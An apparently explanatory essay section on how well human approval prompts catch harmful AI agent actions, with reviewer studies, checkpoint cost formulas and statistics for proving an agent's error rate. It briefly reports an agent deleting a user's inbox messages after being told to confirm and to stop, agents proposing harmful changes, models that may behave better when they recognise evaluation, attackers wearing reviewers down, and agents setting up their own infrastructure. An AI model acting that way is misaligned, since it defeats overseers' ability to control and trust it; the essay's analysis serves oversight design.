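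Better review cannot answer the rest of the objection. Even if a clerk checks every face match correctly, the police may still be wrong to scan crowds, and the checking may make the scanning easier to defend. For ordinary business agents, Green's argument about the burden of proof is more useful. A bank that relies on a clerk to make its payment agent safe should have to show what share of wrong payments the clerk catches, just as it would for a program. If the bank has improved the screen and cut the workload, and the clerk still misses most of the wrong payments in 200 seeded tests, it shouldn't count the approval as a safeguard. It should lower the agent's spending cap or stop it from sending payments until the agent itself is better.

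## How many harmful actions human reviewers catch

Anthropic measured how often people who answer permission prompts in Claude Code catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

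The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

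If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only 6, so people were especially likely to miss the commands that auto mode missed. Using both reviewers would have reduced the share of commands missed only from 11.0% with auto mode alone to 10.4%.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions got longer, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest.

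The 13.6% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 11.6% to 15.8%, so the test's set-up is a bigger concern than chance. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a folder, so a developer might read more carefully at work. On the other hand, people may take extra care when they know they're being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous. A request to delete "old branches" is harder to judge because the danger depends on which branches the user meant.

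Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the result doesn't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a seventh of the people read everything and the rest read nothing. In the second case, an employer could pick better reviewers. The testers also weren't security specialists, whereas the trained airport screeners that Buser and colleagues studied found 79% of real prohibited items.

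Finally, Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it reports no false alarm rate for the testers. Its figure is decent evidence about ordinary users clicking through routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who reviews a few large payments a day.

### A study with plainer prompts

People did much better in an experiment without a company sponsor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

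The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

Several differences could explain why the participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. The session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. More than a third of the prompts were for unrequested actions, so the participants had good reason to be suspicious. An unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and without that item the share of unrequested actions blocked rises to 68%. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

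Asking less often did not help. Another 44 participants used a version in which a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. Another 35 participants first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Yan did not assign all of this last group at random, and cutting prompts from 18 to 10 is a weak test of whether people who get hundreds would review better with fewer. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people will review well as soon as they get fewer prompts.

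### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

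Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. The Gusto engineer Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review well, because they contain more of the dangerous work.

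The share of flagged sessions that contained serious unrequested harm also depends on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained such harm, and the system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the session counts needed to rule this out.

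The comparison may favour manual approval in one respect, because auto mode sessions run longer between interruptions, which gives the agent more chances to do damage in each session. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to the reviewer. To find out, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar sessions to the two modes and count the harm in all of them.

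### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and many people take this as proof of rubber-stamping. But the approval rate depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

approval rate = 1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one harmful request.

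Hospitals also face this ambiguity. Their prescribing software warns doctors about possible allergies, wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Where clinicians or pharmacists judged the overrides afterwards, they found between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending heavily on the type of warning. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually reasonable, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, while overrides of warnings about kidney function were often wrong.

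*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode the most, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The override rate alone does not measure how many overrides were appropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million warnings and gave no reason for 37.7%, so the log alone was little help in telling good decisions from bad ones.

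The 39% refusal rate for plans is ambiguous too. Plans may need more changes than commands do, and a user may send back a sound plan because they prefer a different design. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of careless approval than the gap between the approval rates for commands (97%) and plans (61%), because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. To interpret its own approval rate, an organisation has to check a sample of approved actions or test reviewers with deliberately planted harmful actions.

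### From approving to interrupting

Many users gradually stop approving individual actions. Manual approval was still the default in Claude Code when Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026. The study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

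Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users can refuse an action when asked to approve it, so they rarely need to interrupt.

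That is plausible, but the figures don't show that watching catches as many harmful actions as approving does. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but many of these interruptions are routine guidance. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers the increase small, and even at the higher rate users don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

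The number of human interventions is as hard to interpret as an approval rate, because fewer interventions may mean a better agent or a less attentive user. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

An interruption can also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A reviewer can interrupt a coding task in time if it goes wrong over twenty minutes, but not a payment that leaves the bank in a second.

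### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a source that rarely changed for only about half an hour. Operators who only watch also lose the knowledge they need when something unusual happens. Unlike a dial, an approval prompt stops the agent until the user answers, but the user can answer out of habit.

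Later researchers called the problem automation complacency, meaning that people check a machine poorly because they expect it to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. A developer who answers prompts while writing something else has competing tasks of this kind. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training does not remove it.

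The rarity of harmful actions also makes them harder to catch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these explanations. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. For example, a reviewer who scores each command for suspicion from 0 to 100 might at first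 refuse anything above 50, but after a week of harmless commands refuse only what scores above 80. They could still recognise a suspicious command, but they would let more of them through. They would also raise fewer false alarms, so they may look more efficient to a manager.

The size of this shift is uncertain because small studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The shift was larger when people learned after each search whether they had been right, presumably because they were constantly told that there had been nothing to find. A reviewer whose approvals never lead to trouble gets similar feedback.

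People's tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to reverse. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was to insert short bursts of searches in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. These were searches of images, so the numbers don't carry over to commands or payments. But if the pattern does, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's harmful proposals as the agent improves and those proposals become rarer.

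Records from primary care clinics suggest that the number and repetition of prompts affect clinicians' responses more than total workload does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about vaccines, screening and other recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference, and their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This fits the view that routine prompts draw attention away from important ones better than it fits the idea that people tire of a prompt after seeing it for long enough.

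Even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, running a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the reviewer can't see from the command alone. Because the study covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often review works.

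Attackers could also deliberately wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A catch rate measured on accidental mistakes may therefore overstate how many attacks reviewers would catch. People do stop some serious attempts. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, a human reviewer refused a harmful code change that an agent had proposed, but AISI's *Incident Report* adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

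### What a checkpoint is worth

The earlier formula, p × c × L, gives the loss that a checkpoint prevents per action. The checkpoint is worth having if that loss is greater than what it costs per action.

Over N actions, the checkpoint prevents losses of N × p × c × L, where L is the loss from each harmful action that goes through. Against this, each action costs t in reviewing time and d in delay, and each of the N × (1 − p) × f false alarms costs F. The value of the checkpoint is therefore:

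V = N × [p × c × L − t − d − (1 − p) × f × F]

In this example, the share of harmful actions, the loss from each and the costs in money are invented. An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Each harmful action loses $4,000, so without a checkpoint the ten harmful actions cost $40,000. The human reviewer catches 13.6% of them and spends 8 seconds on each prompt, as in Yan's study, at $60 an hour. The delay from human review costs another 10 cents per action, and each false alarm costs a dollar. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of prompts, and some of those refusals usefully redirect the agent, so 3% is a reasonable upper estimate of their false alarm rate. The automatic reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions, has the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's March tests and costs one cent per action, including delay.

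| | Human reviewer | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Loss prevented | $5,440 | $35,600 |
| Reviewing time or running cost | $1,333 | $100 |
| Delay | $1,000 | Included above |
| False alarms | $300 | $40 |
| Value of the checkpoint | $2,807 | $35,460 |

On these assumptions, the human checkpoint is barely worth having. It saves more than it costs if a harmful action causes a loss of more than about $1,940, compared with about $16 for the automatic reviewer. If the human reviewer's catch rate falls to 5%, as it did after 50 prompts, the checkpoint prevents $2,000 of losses and costs $2,633. The automatic reviewer's advantage doesn't depend much on its exact catch rate. If it caught 83% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's small set of real overreaching actions, it would still prevent $33,200 of losses.

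A safer agent changes the result more for the human reviewer than for the automatic one. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the human reviewer would still cost about $2,630 but prevent only $544 of losses, even if their catch rate didn't fall as harmful actions became rarer. The automatic reviewer would still have a net benefit of about $3,400.

Having a person review actions as well as the program adds little if the person answers every prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 6 commands out of 1,053 that auto mode had missed. At that rate, a person would prevent another $228 of losses across the 10,000 actions, so a harmful action would have to cost more than about $46,000 for the extra review to pay for itself. This estimate is based on only six commands, and a specialist with better information might catch many more.

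The calculation changes considerably if the organisation can narrow the review to 500 actions that include all ten harmful ones. A person could spend two minutes on each for $1,000, which is less than it costs to look at all 10,000 for eight seconds each. If the extra time and information raised the catch rate to 60%, the human checkpoint would be worth about $22,900. Nobody has shown that it would rise that far, and Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. The saving also depends on sorting the actions correctly, because a harmful action outside the 500 would get no human review.

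Expected loss is a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the organisation. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million adds only $100 to the expected loss per action, but a company that couldn't survive the loss should prevent the agent from causing it. The formula also leaves out other purposes of approval, such as finding out what the user wants and establishing who is responsible. A developer can reasonably keep an approval prompt that catches almost no dangerous commands because it lets them steer the work, as long as they don't count it as protection.

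## How much a clean record can prove

Before a bank lets its payment agent work without approval, it needs to know how often the agent would send a wrong payment. Suppose reviewers check 250 payments and find no errors. (Utah chose the same number for its trial of AI prescription renewals.) The agent may never err, but an agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong would still have a 29% chance of producing the same record.

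### The rule of three

If every payment has the same probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the bank rules out a value of p only if an agent with that error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value it can't rule out is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

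p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The bank needs about 30,000 clean cases to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule when a report on more than 30 patients shows no complications from an operation.

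For smaller numbers the exact formula is better. Ten clean cases leave open an error rate of up to 25.9%, so the bank couldn't rule out that its agent gets a quarter of its actions wrong. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this figure to argue against the common practice of exempting an action from approval after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber work for a company that makes software for approving and blocking agents' actions. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a separate figure. Someone who began by thinking every error rate equally likely would put it at 1 in 12, or about 8%.

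One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so if one of the bank's 250 payments was wrong, the upper bound rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. The table shows how many cases the bank needs to rule out different failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
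| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A sensible test allows for a failure or two, because good agents often miss a perfect score. An agent that errs once in 30,000 payments is three times as safe as a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 payments without an error. The bank should fix the number of cases and permitted failures before it starts, because extending the test after each failure until the agent passes raises the chance of passing a bad agent above 5%.

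Taneja and Weber's own software has a version of this problem. It exempts an action after an unbroken run of approvals, and resets the count to zero whenever a person refuses the action. With a tolerance of 5%, the run has to be 59 long. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing the run on its first attempt, but it can try again after each refusal. Taneja and Weber calculate that it would need 392 approvals on average, and they present this as the effort the method requires. It also means that an agent with the failure rate the rule is supposed to exclude will eventually qualify. By the same formula, even an agent that fails 10% of the time would qualify after about 5,000 requests on average. Counting every case in a fixed sample avoids this.

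### What weak review does to the record

The rule of three assumes that someone would have noticed each failure. If reviewers catch only a share c of the wrong payments, an error turns up in the record with probability p × c, and the rule limits that product instead of p. The bound on the real error rate is therefore:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × c)

If the bank's reviewer has the same 13.6% catch rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the agent's true error rate could be as high as about 8.8% even after 250 cases with no errors found. The agent could have sent 22 wrong payments without anyone noticing. The bank would need more than 1,800 clean cases to bring that upper bound back to 1.2%. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the bound after 250 clean cases is 2%.

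The catch rate is also an estimate. The clerk who stopped five of 20 seeded payments might catch anywhere from 11% to 47%, which puts the bound after 250 clean cases between about 2.6% and 11%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result increasingly cautious, so the 11% is more cautious than the label "95%" suggests. The bank would learn more from running another hundred seeded tests than from debating which end of the range to use.

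A customer whose money doesn't arrive will usually complain even if the reviewer missed the error, so the bank could wait two months before counting a payment as clean. Waiting raises the effective catch rate for missing payments, but not for mistakes that nobody outside the bank has reason to notice, such as an agent copying account details into the wrong file.

It also matters whether the log counts the errors that a clerk catches. Suppose the agent proposes 250 payments and the clerk stops the five that are wrong. A log of payments sent would be clean, although the agent erred 2% of the time. Taneja and Weber concede that their log has this weakness, because it counts runs approved by a person who is then removed. To measure the agent, the bank has to count every refused or corrected proposal as a failure, as the Digital Apprentice's promotion rule does.

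### Why rare catastrophes escape the method

Carmakers faced the problem of proving safety from a clean record before developers of AI agents did. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to prove that the cars do no worse than human drivers on those measures.

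A contributor to the mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why there should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This objection is stronger for agents, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a popular agent may take 30,000 actions in minutes. But the pooled record describes the average customer, and the bank's payment system may be different. If the agents are doing real work, the developer is also exposing its customers to the danger it wants to measure.

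For some systems even a large fleet isn't enough. Aircraft computers may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that one such computer would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed, and that with 10,000 copies the first failure would still take 114 years. They make an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. An agent that files five regulatory reports a week also acts rarely, and a bank could test it on a year's worth of reports in an afternoon, though someone would still have to check whether each report was right.

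Developers could run far fewer tests by testing an agent and its reviewer separately and multiplying their failure rates, but the result is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions and the reviewer misses one in 1,000 mistakes. If their failures were independent, one action in a million would do harm, and a few thousand tests of each could show it. Butler and Finelli show that proving independence at such low rates takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. They also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

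Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the difficulty in a form that is easier to remember. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one clean month, the system has an even chance of staying clean for another month and a 1 in 13 chance of staying clean for another year. An observer would need to see nine clean months to be 90% sure of the next one.

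Fixing the faults that turn up does not help much with the rarest ones, because testers find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The agent actions people worry about most are the hardest to clear this way. A company that could tolerate losing its production database once in ten million actions would need a record of 30 million clean ones. Taneja and Weber therefore bar 13 of their 33 classes of action from ever earning an exemption, including deployments, destructive commands and changes to access rights. This is a sensible default but somewhat too strict as a principle, since a destructive command in a disposable test environment destroys nothing of value. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they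 ever set one numerical limit for all systems. How much anyone can prove depends on the system and on what other evidence there is.

### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian methods can take that other evidence into account. The bank states what it believed about the agent's error rate before the test, then updates the belief with the results. But people rarely know enough to state a complete set of beliefs, so they make up the rest, and when the test finds no failures, the answer depends heavily on what they made up.

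Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a conservative version of the method for self-driving cars. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. With a clean record, that is the one that puts the other 10% on an error rate just above the limit the bank wants to prove. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and b the limit, the confidence after n clean cases is at least:

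θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the 90% statement, the Bayesian figure reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean cases, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. The rule of three describes how often a bad agent would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular agent. But organisations use both to decide whether to go ahead.

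The saving depends almost entirely on the starting confidence of 90%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 32,700 clean cases, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the number required. If the bank claims 90% when its evidence supports only 50%, then after 8,300 clean cases it will be 95% confident when it should be 68% confident.

Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on what happened to similar systems that passed the same checks, or on simple safety devices that engineers can verify by conventional means. For a payment agent, such a device could be an ordinary program that stops any payment whose account number doesn't match the customer's instruction. That is a far better basis for the prior than the developer's good reputation. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has worked in all of n earlier projects, an observer who started out ignorant should put the chance of success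 in the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row, and here each success would have to be an agent already shown to err no more than once in 100,000 payments.

### Similar cases, separate failures

All these calculations depend on future cases resembling past ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that software which is reliable for one user may be unreliable for another, and that nobody could measure how much more demanding one setting is than another. The mix of cases can also change within one bank. If only ten of the 250 payments went abroad, the error rate for foreign payments could still be as high as 26%. If the bank then wins many customers who send money abroad, it is relying on those ten cases.

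They also assume that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. But agents tend to repeat their mistakes, because the same model handles the same kind of input with the same instructions. Suppose the 250 payments came in 25 batches of ten, and the agent gets either all or none of a batch right. The bank then has only 25 independent cases, and the bound is about 11% instead of 1.2%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a related result for tests that do produce failures: it takes more testing to become confident when the failures come one after another than when the same number are spread out.

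For approval of finished work, the bank should count each whole task as a case, rather than each step. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent which gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only about 36% of 20-step tasks, if errors are independent and every step has to succeed. Counting the steps in these tasks would make the record 20 times longer without making the work any safer.

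Harm that takes several steps is harder to judge from a record of failed attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines how much testing would show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous chain of steps, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The answer depends on whether a failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If a chain has three steps that each work in one attempt out of ten, an agent that has to start again after every failure has about a 2.5% chance of finishing within 30 attempts. The chance rises to 59% if the agent keeps its progress, for instance in files that survive between sessions. Testers who wipe the environment after each run may therefore get a clean record that doesn't apply to an agent with lasting memory.

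### A new model needs a new record

The rule of three applies only to the agent that did the work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

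Models and tools change every few months or faster, which limits how much a record can show in practice. In the examples Hsu and colleagues give for their scheme, a bank's evidence about an agent lasts a month at most. An agent that handles 100 payments a day collects about 3,000 cases in that time. With no errors, that is enough to establish an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but not below 1 in 10,000. To establish the lower rate before the evidence expired, the bank would have to process 1,000 payments a day.

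Starting from zero after every update throws away information, though. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to carry some evidence over from an old version of a car to a new one, provided the assessor can justify a belief about how the two failure rates are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that relies on the assumption that the change was an improvement. This assumption is hard to defend for a language model, because an update can improve average performance and still introduce new mistakes. The bank can check part of the assumption by running the new model on last month's payments and examining every case where the two versions' outputs differ. A short test of this kind may show that the update is worse, but it can't rule out rare new faults.

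### Behaviour once approval is gone

Even with the same model, tools and payments, the agent might behave differently when nobody has to approve its actions. One innocent reason is that no reviewer is there to refuse a mistaken action and send the agent back, so the agent builds its next steps on the mistake. A record collected under approval contains no examples of mistakes building up in this way.

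The other, more troubling reason is that an agent may behave better when it expects a check. In recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, some developers have described models that show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated. An agent may not need much skill to recognise an approval checkpoint, because its instructions or the pauses in its work can give it away. If the agent does behave better under supervision, a longer supervised record doesn't help, and even thirty thousand clean payments would be weak evidence about the first unsupervised one. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily misbehave outside it, and an ordinary payment agent may well act the same way with or without supervision, but the rule of three can't show whether it does. Hsu and colleagues include how to keep tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them in their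 list of open research questions.

A bank could test directly whether removing approval changes the error rate. It could switch off approval for a randomly chosen half of the actions that it can undo, without telling the agent which ones, and have a clerk check all of them afterwards. If the error rate is 1% with approval and 2% without, the bank needs about 2,300 actions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the bank switched approval on or off for whole tasks, the experiment would also pick up the effect of mistakes that spread within a task. It would not catch a model that behaves well until it can make a large payment, because no bank should include large payments in the experiment.

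### Why a 50% success rate can't set the threshold

Developers often describe progress with the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A ten-hour horizon doesn't show that an agent can safely work alone for even an hour or two, because it gives the task length at which half the attempts fail, and a bank wants to know the length at which one in 10,000 fails.

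Estimating an agent's 99.99% horizon from its 50% horizon requires an assumption about how its success rate changes with task length. If failures occur at a constant rate as the agent works, an agent that succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks reaches 99.99% success only on tasks of about five seconds. If halving the task length instead quadruples the odds of success, the same agent reaches 99.99% on tasks of six minutes. Choosing between these assumptions would require running very large numbers of short tasks, which again requires sample sizes like those in the table.

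The time horizon also counts an agent as failing when it gives up on a task, though giving up may do no harm. An agent that deletes a colleague's files while finishing its task may count as a success. The time horizon is useful for deciding which tasks are worth giving to an agent, but it wasn't designed to determine which of the agent's actions need approval.

### What can supplement a record

Testing an agent on hard cases can save a lot of time. Suppose a bank knows that its agent makes mistakes only when two customers have nearly identical names, which is true of one payment in 1,000. If the agent handles 30 such payments correctly, its failure rate on them is below about 10%, and its overall error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Showing the same with ordinary payments would take about 30,000 of them. This holds only if the agent fails in no other situation, because the 30 cases don't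 test for kinds of harmful action that nobody thought of.

Simulation makes it easy to run many cases, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once computers could run enormous numbers of tests, the weak point became whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the program judging the results was correct. If the bank uses another AI model to judge the results and that model misses 40% of the errors, the bank must again divide by a catch rate of 60%.

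The bank can also run the agent without letting it act. Clerks repair the failed payments as usual, the agent prepares its own repair for each one, and a program compares the two. *From Determinism to Delegation* describes a shadow mode roughly like this as the first stage of deployment. Because the clerk works out an answer without seeing the agent's, the comparison should catch far more errors than a clerk asked to approve the agent's repairs would. It works best for short tasks with one right answer. In a longer task, the agent never has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions, so the test misses some of what could go wrong.

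The bank can also remove human approval for some answers and keep it for others. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method in which experts grade answers from a pilot, and the organisation uses the grades to compare rules for which answers the AI may release without review. It selects the rule that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate among them under a set limit. It also controls the chance of picking a rule that breaks the limit, even though it tests many rules at once. Separate tests don't give that protection. Taneja and Weber admit that their software has no such correction, so an operator with 100 separate counters might wrongly exempt about five of them. The paper's method suits limits of a few percent, but for a limit of 1 in 10,000, the experts would still have to grade tens of thousands of released answers.

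Sampled review after removal provides the one kind of evidence the earlier record lacks, which is how the agent performs without approval. If it makes 1,000 payments a day and a clerk checks a random 100, a clean month brings the bound down to about 1 in 1,000, assuming the clerk misses nothing. To get this evidence, the bank has to let the other 900 payments a day go through unchecked, but it can limit the risk by starting small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, which limits the early deployment of self-driving cars and expands it as safe operation accumulates.

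Unlike all of these, containment reduces the harm each error can do rather than providing information about the agent's error rate. The bank therefore needs to know less about that rate.

### From a tolerated loss to a number of cases

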